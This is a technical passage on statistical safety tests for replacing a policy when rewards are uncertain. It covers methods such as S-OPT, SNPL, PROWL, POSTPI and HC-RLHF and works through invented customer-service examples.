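Finding the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the lowest difference in value between one given policy and the current policy is NP-hard, because the same transitions must apply to both. Separate bounds are easier to compute because each policy can have its own worst or best transitions.

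The search becomes tractable if the transitions under the incumbent's actions are known exactly. The practical algorithm assumes they are, because the incumbent usually produced most of the data, but its guarantee depends on that assumption. In a simulation of customers using a website, averaged over 40 runs, the algorithm did much better than the other methods when data were scarce. Trusting the estimated transitions could produce a policy significantly worse than the incumbent.

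Uncertain rewards are easier to handle when the transitions are known. If f(s, a) is how often a policy takes action a in situation s, with less weight on later steps where the problem calls for it, then

Δ(r) = Σ [f₁(s, a) − f₀(s, a)] × r(s, a)

This difference is linear in r. If linear constraints define the plausible set, as they do for the staff records, linear programming can find the lowest difference quickly. If λ is the only unknown, it is enough to check the two ends of its interval.

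Comparing a new policy with a fixed incumbent helps because the best policy can change with the reward function. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) describes a 2009 result by Xu and Mannor on minimising the largest shortfall from the best policy, a problem that is NP-hard even when the transitions are known.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied baseline regret to uncertain rewards, averaging over the worst cases instead of using only the single worst. In one experiment, a demonstrator crossed a grid using only white squares, so the reward for red squares remained uncertain. The most cautious policy judged by its own value took a shortcut through a red square, while the most cautious policy judged by its value relative to the demonstrator's avoided red squares.

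Subtracting the baseline also works when unrecorded information, such as a doctor's impression of a patient, influenced the logged decisions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bounds the worst-case difference in value between a new policy and a baseline such as standard care, and certifies an improvement when the new policy is better even at that bound.

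### Value differences from behaviour

Under some assumptions about behaviour, an analyst can find the value difference without identifying the reward function at all, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first posted in December 2025. As in other inverse reinforcement learning, the evidence is a record of what someone does. That person's *behaviour policy*, π_b, gives the probability of each action. For a single decision, the model extends Bradley–Terry from two options to any number:

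π_b(a|s) = e^r(a,s) / Σ e^r(a′,s)

The sum covers every available action a′. Taking logarithms gives

log π_b(a|s) = r(a, s) − log Σ e^r(a′,s)

The last term depends only on the situation s, so it cancels when both policies face the same situations. The analyst can therefore compare them using log π_b in place of the true reward.

Suppose the company's staff give refunds to 80% of dissatisfied customers. The logarithms of the probabilities are −0.22 for a refund and −1.61 for a refusal. The true rewards could be 0 and −1.39, or 10 and 8.61, but in either case the reward for a refund is 1.39 higher. The candidate gives refunds to 40% of these customers and the incumbent to 20%, so the candidate's value is higher by 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.28.

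With several steps, the person also considers where each action leads. Let W(s) be the long-run value that the model assigns to situation s, and let γ be the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Then

log π_b(a|s) = r(a, s) + γ E[W(s′)] − W(s)

where s′ is the next situation. Adding these terms along a trajectory, with the usual discounting, makes each γW(s′) cancel the −W of the following step on average. What remains is the total true reward minus W at the starting situation, which neither policy can affect. Van der Laan and colleagues also construct confidence intervals for quantities of this kind, valid in large samples, so a safety test could use their lower ends.

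The earlier staff records gave only a range for λ. This method gives a single value difference because, like the Bradley–Terry model, it links the frequency of each choice to the size of the reward gap. If a manager had told the staff to refuse one refund in five, the method would treat the instruction as a preference. The method also requires the staff to take every action with some positive probability. An action they almost never take gets a very low score, even if they never thought of it.

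The analyst has to know the staff's discount factor and use it to compare the policies. If the staff care only about the current call but the company also cares whether customers return next year, the method can't generally determine the value difference for the company. The transitions also have to be the same as when the staff made their choices. The scale of the rewards is a convention. If the staff were half as sensitive to rewards as the model assumes, a refund would be better by 2.77 instead of 1.39. The sign would be the same, but the company couldn't use the result to check whether the difference meets a required margin.

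In the model, the staff can also act on information that the analyst cannot see. A policy that always gave refunds would score 0.28 higher than the staff, because the calculation leaves out their reasons for refusing 20% of cases. If they had spotted fraud in those cases, the automatic policy could be worse. Comparing the candidate with the incumbent avoids this error if neither policy has access to the signs of fraud and if, as the model assumes, the hidden factors are independent of the recorded situation and favour no particular action on average.

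## A test that allows for both uncertainties

High-confidence policy improvement allows for limited data about behaviour but needs a known reward function. The comparisons in the previous section covered every plausible reward function but took the policies' behaviour as known. One test can allow for both by dividing the error budget δ into two parts, δ_R for the plausible set and δ_E for the evaluation:

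1. Choose δ_R and δ_E, which add up to δ, before looking at any results.
2. Use people's feedback to build a plausible set C that contains the true reward function R with probability at least 1 − δ_R.
3. Fix the candidate π₁. The search for it may use any data except the evaluation data.
4. For every reward function r in C, use the evaluation data to compute a number L(r). For any single r, L(r) must lie at or below the value difference Δ(r) with probability at least 1 − δ_E.
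5. Return π₁ if L(r) is above zero for every r in C. Otherwise keep π₀.

The company should also refuse if C is empty, meaning that no reward function in the class fits the feedback. Otherwise, step 5 would accept any candidate, because there would be no bounds to check. The guarantee would still hold, since an empty set excludes R and δ_R covers that case, but an empty set is a strong sign that the company has the wrong model of how people choose.

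### Why the two error probabilities add up

Suppose the candidate is worse than the incumbent, so Δ(R) is below zero, and the test accepts it anyway. If C does not contain R, step 2 has failed, which happens with probability at most δ_R. If C does contain R, the test must have found L(R) above zero. But Δ(R) is below zero, so L(R) is higher than the quantity it was supposed to stay below. That happens with probability at most δ_E. By Boole's inequality,

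Pr(false pass) ≤ Pr(R is not in C) + Pr(L(R) > Δ(R)) ≤ δ_R + δ_E

The proof uses the bound at only one reward function, R. Errors in the other bounds can't cause a false pass, so the test needs no correction for the number of reward functions in C, even if there are infinitely many. Adding a reward function gives the test another chance to fail, unlike adding a candidate, which gives it another chance to pass.

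Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) also says it needs no correction, because the researcher has only one opportunity to make the error. *Familial inference* (2022) applies the idea to a continuous family of hypotheses and rejects the overall hypothesis only after rejecting every member. The company would need a correction if it wanted to publish the whole list of bounds and claim that they all hold at once.

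An intersection-union test often produces fewer false passes than its budget allows. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests, each with error probability α, where neither effect is real. Both tests succeed by chance with probability α², or 0.25% when α is 5%. The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, describes a trade-off for trials in which a drug must work on two or more measures. Requiring success on all of them makes a false claim of benefit less likely but can also make the trial more likely to miss a real benefit.

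The two-part error budget also comes from statistics. *Testing in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2012) traces it to a 1985 paper by Loh and later work by Berger and Boos (1994) and Silvapulle (1996). A nuisance parameter, such as λ here, is an unknown quantity that affects a test but is not what the tester wants to learn. Berger and Boos work with p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if there were no real improvement. As *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) explains, their method finds the largest p-value over a confidence set for the nuisance parameter, then adds the probability δ_R that the set misses the true value. Passing when this total is at most δ is the same as requiring a pass at level δ_E = δ − δ_R for every value in the set.

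### Which data the test can reuse

L(R) has its stated error probability only if the evaluation data had no influence on the choice of candidate. A team breaks this condition if it adjusts a rejected candidate and tests it again on the same data, because the first result guided the adjustment.

However, the company can train the candidate on the same feedback comparisons that it uses to build C, because whether C contains R does not depend on which candidate the search picks. If C misses R, the search may well find a candidate that looks good under every reward function in C and is bad under R, but δ_R already covers every case in which C misses R.

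This holds only for a set that covers the whole reward function. Such a set can be much wider than an interval for one candidate's value difference, as it was for the reward with 2,048 weights. The narrower interval is valid if the feedback was not used to choose the candidate. A company that trained its candidate on the comparisons has to use the wide set or collect new comparisons for the test.

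The company can also use one plausible set for many tests. Because the set is the same each time, the probability that it omits R counts only once. The total error probability for k tests with fresh evaluation data is therefore at most δ_R + kδ_E. For twelve monthly tests with δ_R = δ_E = 0.025, the bound is 0.325, compared with 0.60 if the company counted both errors every month. The calculation assumes that what people want stays the same all year.

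### Checking only the corners

Step 4 asks for a bound at every reward function in C, which may be an infinite set. For linear rewards, a few of them are often enough. Let w be the list of weights in the reward and Δ̂ the list of estimated differences between the two policies, such as the differences in resolutions and harmful errors. Σ is the covariance matrix of these estimates, with their squared standard errors on the diagonal. The estimated value difference is w·Δ̂ and its standard error is √(wᵀΣw), so under a normal approximation the lower bound is

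L(w) = w·Δ̂ − z√(wᵀΣw)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ_E. In the invented example, w is (1, −λ), Δ̂ is (0.10, 0.04), and Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.02² and 0.01².

Take two lists of weights, u and v, and a mixture of them, w = tu + (1 − t)v, with t between 0 and 1. The estimated value difference at w is the same mixture of the differences at u and v. The standard error is at most the same mixture of the two standard errors, because errors in different estimates can partly cancel but never do worse than add up. Subtracting z times the standard error therefore gives

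L(w) ≥ tL(u) + (1 − t)L(v)

A function with this property is called concave. The right-hand side is an average of L(u) and L(v), so L(w) can't be lower than both.

A *polytope* is a region with flat sides, such as an interval, a polygon or a cube, and every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. The lowest bound over a polytope is therefore always at a corner. If λ is the only unknown, the corners are the two ends of its interval.

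The argument also works for Hoeffding's inequality, where the margin depends on the range of possible scores. The argument can fail for the capped inequality of Thomas and colleagues, because the capped score for a mixture of two rewards isn't the mixture of the capped scores.

The corner result also applies to groups of reward models. A candidate that passes under each of ten reward models also passes under every weighted average of them. The candidate may still fail under the true reward function if all ten models share an error.

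There can be too many corners to check. If each of k weights has its own interval, there are 2ᵏ corners, or 1,024 for ten weights and about a million for twenty. Curved sets are harder because they have no corners to list. The lowest bound can be anywhere on the edge, and a search that moves downhill from one starting point may stop before reaching it. The company would then overestimate the lowest bound and might accept a candidate that the test should reject.

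One way to look for the worst case is to test many points. *Monte Carlo method for constructing confidence intervals* (2022), from the NOvA physics experiment, does this for several unknown quantities by testing 11 values in each dimension, or 1,331 combinations. The worst case could still lie between the points. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) instead uses branch and bound, which divides the set into pieces and computes limits on the worst case until they are enough to make the decision.

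A simpler solution is to enclose the curved set in a polytope. This adds reward functions to C, which can only make the test stricter, so the guarantee still holds. In the earlier survey, the confidence region for the two weights was a circle, which gave values of λ from about 1.6 to 2.8. Enclosing the circle in a square would widen this range to about 1.5 to 3.2.

### The invented example with both uncertainties

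Suppose the company has enough staff records for the interval from 0.5 to 3 to contain λ with 97.5% confidence. It splits δ = 0.05 equally, so δ_R and δ_E are both 0.025 and z is 1.96. The lower bounds at the two ends are

L(0.5) = 0.08 − 1.96 × √(0.02² + 0.5² × 0.01²) ≈ 0.040

L(3) = −0.02 − 1.96 × √(0.02² + 3² × 0.01²) ≈ −0.091

The second bound is below zero, so the new policy fails the test. The table shows how these bounds would change if larger trials gave the same estimates. It also includes λ = 1.2, the upper limit when the staff had tried the slightly slower pace.

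| Amount of trial data | Bound at λ = 0.5 | Bound at λ = 1.2 | Bound at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.040 | 0.006 | −0.091 |
| Four times | 0.060 | 0.029 | −0.055 |
| A hundred times | 0.076 | 0.047 | −0.027 |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0.052 | −0.020 |

If the estimated rates are right, no amount of trial data will get this candidate accepted while λ = 3 remains plausible, because the candidate is worse at λ = 3. A larger trial would help only if it showed that the estimates were wrong, so the company needs evidence about λ instead.

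The records of the slower pace provide it. With λ between 0.5 and 1.2, again at 97.5% confidence, both bounds are above zero, so the candidate narrowly passes. If the estimated rates are correct, it would pass in about 61% of repeated trials of the original size and 99% of trials four times as large.

The earlier test, which assumed λ = 1, would have passed this candidate 85% of the time, even if the true λ was 3. With an interval of 0.5 to 3, the combined test passes it in about 0.6% of trials. This protection depends on the interval containing the true λ. If the company used 0.5 to 1.2 and the true λ was 3, the false-pass rate would be 61%. The guarantee still holds only because a valid method produces such an interval at most 2.5% of the time.

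Splitting the error budget equally is rarely best. Suppose a survey estimates λ at 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, and C contains every λ from zero up to a one-sided upper limit. The bound is then lowest at that limit.

| δ_R | δ_E | Upper limit for λ | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 1.18 | −0.001 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 1.20 | 0.006 |
| 0.010 | 0.040 | 1.23 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 1.31 | 0.008 |

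Moving λ by one standard error changes the value difference by only 0.004, while the trial's standard error is about 0.023, so giving most of the budget to the trial raises the lowest bound. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) uses a similarly uneven split, with a 99.9% interval for its nuisance parameter. In its example, the largest p-value over the interval was 0.17, compared with 0.16 at the true value. The company has to choose the split in advance, because trying several and keeping one that passes would give the candidate extra chances to pass.

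### Requiring improvement on every objective

Requiring a new policy to do at least as well as the current one on every outcome removes the need to estimate λ, as does the separate limit on harmful errors described earlier. A policy that meets this requirement is no worse under any reward that adds up the outcomes with non-negative weights. The invented candidate would fail it.

Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, developed two methods of this kind for data with several recorded rewards. The user chooses weights that determine what the search maximises. Whatever the weights, the new policy should be no worse than the baseline on any of the rewards, so badly chosen weights should only reduce the improvement.

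The first method, S-OPT, extends SPIBB, which stays close to the baseline policy where data are scarce. In each situation, S-OPT multiplies the change in each action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, and keeps the total below a limit ε. It also requires the new policy's estimated performance on each reward to be no worse than the baseline's. The second method, H-OPT, extends high-confidence policy improvement by computing a lower bound for each of the d rewards, with an error probability of δ/d for each.

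The theoretical guarantee for S-OPT is weak, and the evidence that S-OPT is safe comes from the experiments. The guarantee allows the new policy's value to fall below the baseline's by up to ε/(1 − γ) times the largest possible value, where γ is the discount factor. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so with ε = 0.01, the smallest fixed setting tested, the permitted loss equals the largest possible value.

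S-OPT and H-OPT were tested on 100 random grid worlds, with one reward for reaching a goal and another for avoiding pits. Simply optimising the weighted sum of the rewards often made one of them worse, regardless of the amount of data. S-OPT and H-OPT kept this failure rate below the permitted 10% with anything from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. With ε tuned, S-OPT also improved more than H-OPT from the same amount of data.

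A second study used the hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. One reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The other deducted 10 points for every treatment decision that was rare in the training data. The table shows off-policy estimates for four policies.

| Policy | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary optimisation of survival | 97.7 | 27.6 |
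| S-OPT, maximising survival | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| S-OPT, maximising both | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The survival scores are hard to believe. Ignoring discounting, a score of 97.7 means about 99% of patients survive, compared with 82% under the clinicians. Satija and colleagues warn that these estimates are only a proxy for real performance. The comparison of treatments is more convincing. In 722 of the 750 patient states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Ordinary optimisation recommended them in 562 of those states, and S-OPT with both objectives recommended them in 93.

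The last two rows of the table also show that S-OPT's search can miss a much better eligible policy. By these estimates, the policy that maximised both rewards met both safety requirements and had a much higher survival score than the one S-OPT found when set to maximise survival alone.

Splitting the data, as H-OPT does, can also make a test miss improvements, especially small ones. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use all the data for both the search and the test. The method was designed for experiments with a goal, such as keeping more users, and "guardrail" outcomes that must not get much worse, such as cost.

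For each policy on a list, SNPL computes a lower bound on every required difference from the baseline and takes the lowest. It adds random noise to that bound and keeps the policy if the result is above a threshold, which is also noisy. The noise limits how much any one person's record can affect which policies survive, so the selection cannot fit the data too closely. SNPL then recomputes the bounds for the surviving policies on the same data, using a stricter error level (about 0.08 instead of 0.10 with the settings in the experiments). It chooses the policy with the best estimated goal outcome among those whose bounds are all above zero, or keeps the baseline if there are none.

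The main experiment tested policies for choosing which users of a large technology company should receive text messages. The new policy had to keep more users and could raise costs by at most 50%. There were 2,949 possible policies and about 13,000 observations. With bounds that hold at any sample size and 12,000 observations, SNPL found an acceptable change in 99% of simulated runs and made no false passes. The other methods either split the data or corrected for all 2,949 policies, and the best of them found an acceptable change in 34% of runs. With approximate bounds and at most 500 observations, up to 44% of the changes recommended by one of the splitting methods were errors.

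These runs drew repeatedly from the same 13,000 observations, so they are only one test of the method. SNPL did much worse on artificial data with larger effects. With 500 policies to choose from, it found a change in 19% of runs, while the simple correction for testing every policy found one in 63%. Cho and colleagues present SNPL as a method for weak effects and long lists of policies.

SNPL and H-OPT make their bounds stricter as the number of objectives grows. A decision about one fixed candidate doesn't need this correction, for the same reason that the combined test needs no correction for the number of rewards. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves this for product experiments in which every guardrail has to pass. With two objectives and δ = 0.05, dropping the correction reduces the margin from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors, so the test needs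 about 30% less data. SNPL still has to correct for the number of policies that survive its selection.

Both studies assume that the data record every objective. Satija and colleagues also assume that the baseline policy is known and that it produced the data, though they cite later work that estimates the baseline policy instead. Their guarantees for S-OPT cover only problems with finitely many states and actions. SNPL needs a finite list of policies and the exact probability with which the experiment assigned each treatment, and it covers only single decisions, not sequences. Neither method protects against unrecorded harm, such as the cancelled orders that the company's survey left out.

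### Lowering each reward by a certified error

Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, deal with a recorded reward that may be too optimistic. Their method, PROWL, chooses between two treatments for each patient. It needs a certificate U, which is a limit on how far the recorded reward can exceed the true one:

true reward ≥ recorded reward − U

PROWL subtracts U from every recorded reward, replaces any negative result with zero, and learns a policy from these lowered rewards. A policy's average lowered reward can't exceed its true value, so a lower confidence bound on that average is also a lower bound on the true value. If U is the same for every patient and treatment and no result is negative, subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best.

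PROWL doesn't have to split its sample because its confidence bound covers all policies in the class at once, with a larger margin for results that depend more heavily on the data. But the margin is wide. For a trial that assigns treatments by a fair coin, the simpler of the paper's two bounds subtracts at least 0.116 with 1,000 patients and 0.037 with 10,000, at 95% confidence and on a scale from 0 to 1.

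If U has to be estimated, the estimate must come from a separate sample. If the certificate is wrong with probability at most α_cert and the confidence bound fails with probability at most δ, then both hold with probability at least (1 − α_cert)(1 − δ). This divides the error budget in two, as before, but the independence of the two samples raises the joint confidence slightly. When α_cert and δ are both 0.025, it is 95.06% instead of 95%.

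Ishikawa and Tamano applied PROWL to a trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury. The reward weighted 14-day survival at 0.60, avoiding dialysis at 0.25 and avoiding worsening of the injury at 0.15. To represent disagreement about these weights, they let the first vary by 0.10 and the other two by 0.05, with the total fixed at 1. They gave each patient the lowest reward that any allowed weights would produce.

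Choosing the worst weights for each patient separately is stricter than necessary. It deducts 0.70 for a patient whose only bad outcome is death, 0.30 for one whose only bad outcome is dialysis, and 0.20 for one whose only bad outcome is a worsening injury. These penalties add up to 1.20, although every allowed set of weights adds up to 1. The combined test would apply the same weights to all patients and both policies. The allowed weights form a polytope with four corners, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), so the test would need only four lower bounds, one for each corner.

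PROWL also bounds the value of one policy, not the difference between two. To use it as a safety test, a company would need an upper bound on the incumbent policy's value as well, and the test would then be as strict as any other that bounds the two values separately.

In simulations where the recorded reward was misleading for some patients, PROWL chose better policies than methods that trusted it, and usually better ones than methods that used the same lowered rewards. The simulations gave PROWL a correct certificate, so they don't show what happens when U is wrong. The gains in the kidney trial were much smaller:

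| Policy | Average lowered reward | Share avoiding the trial's main bad outcomes | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0.905 | 79.7% | 0% |
| PROWL | 0.904 | 79.5% | 50% |
| PROWL without the certificate | 0.904 | 79.4% | 51% |
| Always alert | 0.900 | 78.3% | 100% |

Ishikawa and Tamano conclude that PROWL was the best of the learned policies but that the results do not justify replacing the rule of never sending an alert. Under a safety test with that rule as the incumbent, the rule would have stayed in place because there was no evidence of an improvement.

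## Tests for policies trained on human preferences

S-OPT, SNPL and PROWL use data that record a reward for every outcome. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead trains an assistant on people's choices between responses, without recorded rewards. Two methods published in 2025 add a safety test to RLHF. POSTPI compares a new policy with an initial one under the unobserved true reward function. HC-RLHF checks whether a learned harmfulness score stays below a limit.

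### A guarantee from preferences alone

POSTPI stands for Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement. The user supplies a preference dataset and chooses an initial policy, π_init, and a confidence level, 1 − δ. According to the abstract of the paper by Tse and colleagues, POSTPI then returns a policy worse than π_init under the true reward function with probability at most δ. If π_init is the incumbent, this is the condition for a safe procedure given in the first section. Conventional RLHF, according to the same abstract, has no such guarantee and returns poor policies unacceptably often.

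In the 2015 method, Thomas and colleagues instead compare the new policy's performance with a fixed number, such as 0.0765 clicks per trajectory. Preferences can't provide such a number because they reveal only differences between rewards, but a guarantee relative to another policy is still meaningful.

No algorithm can give this guarantee without assuming something about how people choose. If people might consistently prefer the worse of two trajectories, choices of the better trajectory under R would look exactly like choices of the worse one under −R, the same reward function with every sign reversed. A candidate that is better under R is worse under −R, but an algorithm that has only the preferences would return it equally often in both cases. To keep false passes within δ, the algorithm could change the policy at most a fraction δ of the time, even when the candidate is better. POSTPI's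 guarantee therefore depends on such an assumption, and the distracted customers described earlier show how a common one can fail.

Tse and colleagues support the guarantee with a proof and experiments in Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots do tasks such as reaching a goal without touching hazards. The simulator computes the reward for every trajectory, so experimenters can hide the reward from an algorithm and check afterwards whether the returned policy was worse. Nobody can make this check when the true reward exists only in people's opinions. But if the simulator also generates the preferences, they exactly follow the rules the experimenters programmed.

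According to the abstract, POSTPI reliably provides the guarantee, but no rates of false passes or refusals are given there. An algorithm that always returned π_init would also be perfectly reliable, so reliability alone doesn't show how often POSTPI finds an improvement. Before using POSTPI, a company would want to know how many comparisons it needs to find an improvement most of the time, because people's answers are expensive to collect.

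### Separate scores for help and harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes HC-RLHF, a method by Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier and colleagues. They include Thomas and Niekum, who also worked on POSTPI. The Reinforcement Learning Journal's *RLJ 2025* (2025) lists both papers, and there the title of the HC-RLHF paper ends in "Safety Guarantees" instead of "Safety Constraints". The method has five steps:

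1. People compare pairs of responses, saying which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful.
2. The helpfulness choices train a reward model and the harmfulness choices train a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Both use the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The algorithm splits a collection of prompts into a training set and a test set.
4. Training adjusts the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit τ (tau), with a margin to spare.
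5. The trained model answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If an upper confidence bound on the average cost is at or below τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Most of this comes from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues that includes the two models and the limit but not the margin or the final test.

With separate scores, the company has to choose τ instead of λ. Training multiplies the cost by a penalty, raising the penalty while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average cost is below. The final penalty is whatever keeps the language model within the limit, so it is not an estimate of how much people mind harm.

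The margin in step 4 makes the training limit stricter than the test:

average cost + K × s ≤ τ, where K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the cost scores, B is the number of responses in a training batch and n is the number of test prompts. The multipliers t_B and t_n come from Student's t-test and are about 1.3 at δ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues found by trial that the factors of 4 and 2 gave a good balance between helpfulness and safety.

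Training needs a margin because it checks the limit repeatedly on the same prompts and may find a model that looks safe on them by chance. The experiments used four processors, each handling 32 responses at a time. If B is the total of 128, K is about 0.5, so training aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. The test used 4,000 prompts and requires a margin of only 1.28/√4,000 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations.

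Suppose the cost scores have a standard deviation of 2 and τ is 0. Training aims for an average cost of about −1. A model that averaged only −0.05 on 4,000 test prompts would still pass, because its upper bound would be −0.05 + 1.28 × 2/√4,000 ≈ −0.01. With 1,000 test prompts and the same scores, the bound would be about +0.03 and the model would fail.

The margin also penalises costs far from the average in either direction, because it depends on the standard deviation. With K = 0.5, an extra point of cost counts double for a response two standard deviations above the average and not at all for a response two standard deviations below it. For responses with even lower costs, training slightly favours a higher cost, because unusually harmless responses also increase the spread.

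### What the limit guarantees

HC-RLHF's guarantee concerns the cost model's score, not true harm. If C is the cost model, the theorem says that the probability of returning a language model with an average C above τ is at most δ. Chittepu and colleagues define an unsafe model as one that exceeds this limit. The proof treats the cost model as fixed and applies the t-test to its scores on the test prompts, assuming that their average is normally distributed. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero, so for any other limit the user has to subtract τ from the scores first.)

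In the terms of the combined test, all of the error budget goes to δ_E and none to δ_R. The number of harmfulness comparisons doesn't appear in the bound, so a cost model trained on 100 comparisons gets the same margin as one trained on 100,000. The bound accounts for the limited number of test prompts, but that problem is easier to fix, because a company can generate another 4,000 responses in an afternoon and score them automatically.

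Even as a limit on a score, τ needs a fixed zero point, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide. The table uses the invented policies and two possible cost models. As before, cancelled orders make up 40% of the harmful errors.

| Outcome | Incumbent | Candidate | Cost, model A | Cost, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful error | 90% | 86% | −2 | 1 |
| Wrong delivery date | 6% | 8.4% | −1 | 2 |
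| Cancelled order | 4% | 5.6% | 4 | 7 |

Every cost in model B is 3 higher than in model A, so both models predict the same choices and fit any set of comparisons equally well. The candidate's average cost is −1.58 under model A and +1.42 under model B. With τ = 0, the candidate is safe under model A and unsafe under model B.

Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push scores up for responses labelled harmful and down for those labelled harmless, which helps put the boundary between them near zero. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out and use the plain Bradley–Terry objective, so the zero point depends on details of training, such as the network's starting values. A company could still set a meaningful cutoff by having people judge which responses are acceptable and choosing τ from their answers.

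The incumbent's average cost is −1.70 under model A and +1.30 under model B. The candidate is more harmful under both models, with an average cost 0.12 higher. Under model A, HC-RLHF would still accept the candidate, because the method never compares it with the incumbent. A test of the difference in cost would reject the candidate under either model.

A refusal in HC-RLHF can also leave the user with an unsafe model. The earlier safety tests keep the incumbent when they refuse a candidate. HC-RLHF instead returns "no solution found", which counts as safe by definition, and leaves the user to decide what to do next. The paper suggests going back to a base model, but that model breaks the limit if its average cost is above τ.

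The test does not measure helpfulness, which is part of the training objective. In the invented example, a policy that declined every request would have a value of zero, because it would make no harmful errors and resolve no requests. It would meet any limit on errors, but for λ between 0.5 and 3 its value would be 0.20 to 0.45 per request lower than the incumbent's.

Because the limit applies to an average, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose a model's responses score −2 on ordinary prompts and +8 on prompts that ask for something dangerous. Ignoring sampling error, the model stays within a limit of 0 as long as dangerous prompts make up no more than 20% of the total. The guarantee also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase their requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more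 common.

Training a policy against the cost model can make the model's errors matter more, as in the earlier example with three responses. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains that a reward model with low training error is accurate for the kinds of response common in its training data, but an optimised policy may produce kinds that were very rare there. The test prompts wouldn't reveal the resulting errors, because the same cost model scores the answers.

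A few changes would turn HC-RLHF's test into one for replacing a policy. The company would run both policies on the same test prompts and compute an upper bound on the increase in cost under every plausible cost model. It would do the same for the loss of helpfulness. Because a candidate would have to pass every check, the test would need no correction for multiple comparisons. But requiring that neither score get worse would rule out the trade-offs that λ allows, and the set of plausible cost models would be hard to build when the cost model has billions of parameters.

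### Experiments with small language models

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three language models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. These models have about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial assistants. The researchers first used the public Alpaca dataset to train the models to follow instructions. The preferences came from another public dataset, which labels helpfulness and harmfulness separately.

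Most of the comparisons used the same learned scores as the training. When both methods gave a safe response, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher than Safe RLHF's 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. These figures don't measure whether people would agree. The team also asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model not used in training, to judge responses to 100 new prompts. The table gives HC-RLHF's wins, ties and losses, in that order.

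| Model and question | Against the starting model | Against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | 87 / 2 / 11 | 55 / 15 / 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 85 / 8 / 7 | 46 / 25 / 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 87 / 1 / 12 | 57 / 14 / 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 81 / 8 / 11 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

The comparison with the starting model most closely resembles a decision about replacing a policy, and chance can't explain such large leads. But a model can win more often and still have lower value. If each of the 85 wins on harmlessness were worth 1 point and each of the 7 losses cost 15, the new model would be worse by an average of 0.20 points per prompt.

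The advantage over Safe RLHF is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap at least as large as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as large as 49 to 33 about 10% of the time. The leads on helpfulness are more certain, but the margin probably didn't cause them. A stricter limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, so it can't raise the highest average reward training could reach. The two methods may have differed in how well training went, and each judgement used only one trained model per method.

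The team ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B to measure how often it returns an unsafe model, each time drawing 1,000 training examples at random from the data. The limit was 0 and δ was 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so the result only just supports a rate below 10%. The trials also drew on the same underlying data, so they are less informative than 30 independent ones.

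Every candidate passed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the safety test rejects bad models. It mainly shows that training produced candidates well within the limit, as expected given the large training margin. "Unsafe" again meant an average cost score above the limit, so even a bad error in the cost model would not have counted as a failure.

Another experiment used Llama with 72,000 training examples and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial at each limit and acknowledge that this is too few to estimate Safe RLHF's failure rate. The scale also has no fixed zero point, so it is unclear how much less harmful a model with an average of −12 would be in practice.

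### Estimating value from recorded preferences

HC-RLHF can run its candidate on stored prompts because generating a response takes little compute and harms nobody until someone acts on it. A hospital can't try out a treatment policy this way. It would need off-policy evaluation, which is harder here because the records contain people's judgements instead of rewards.

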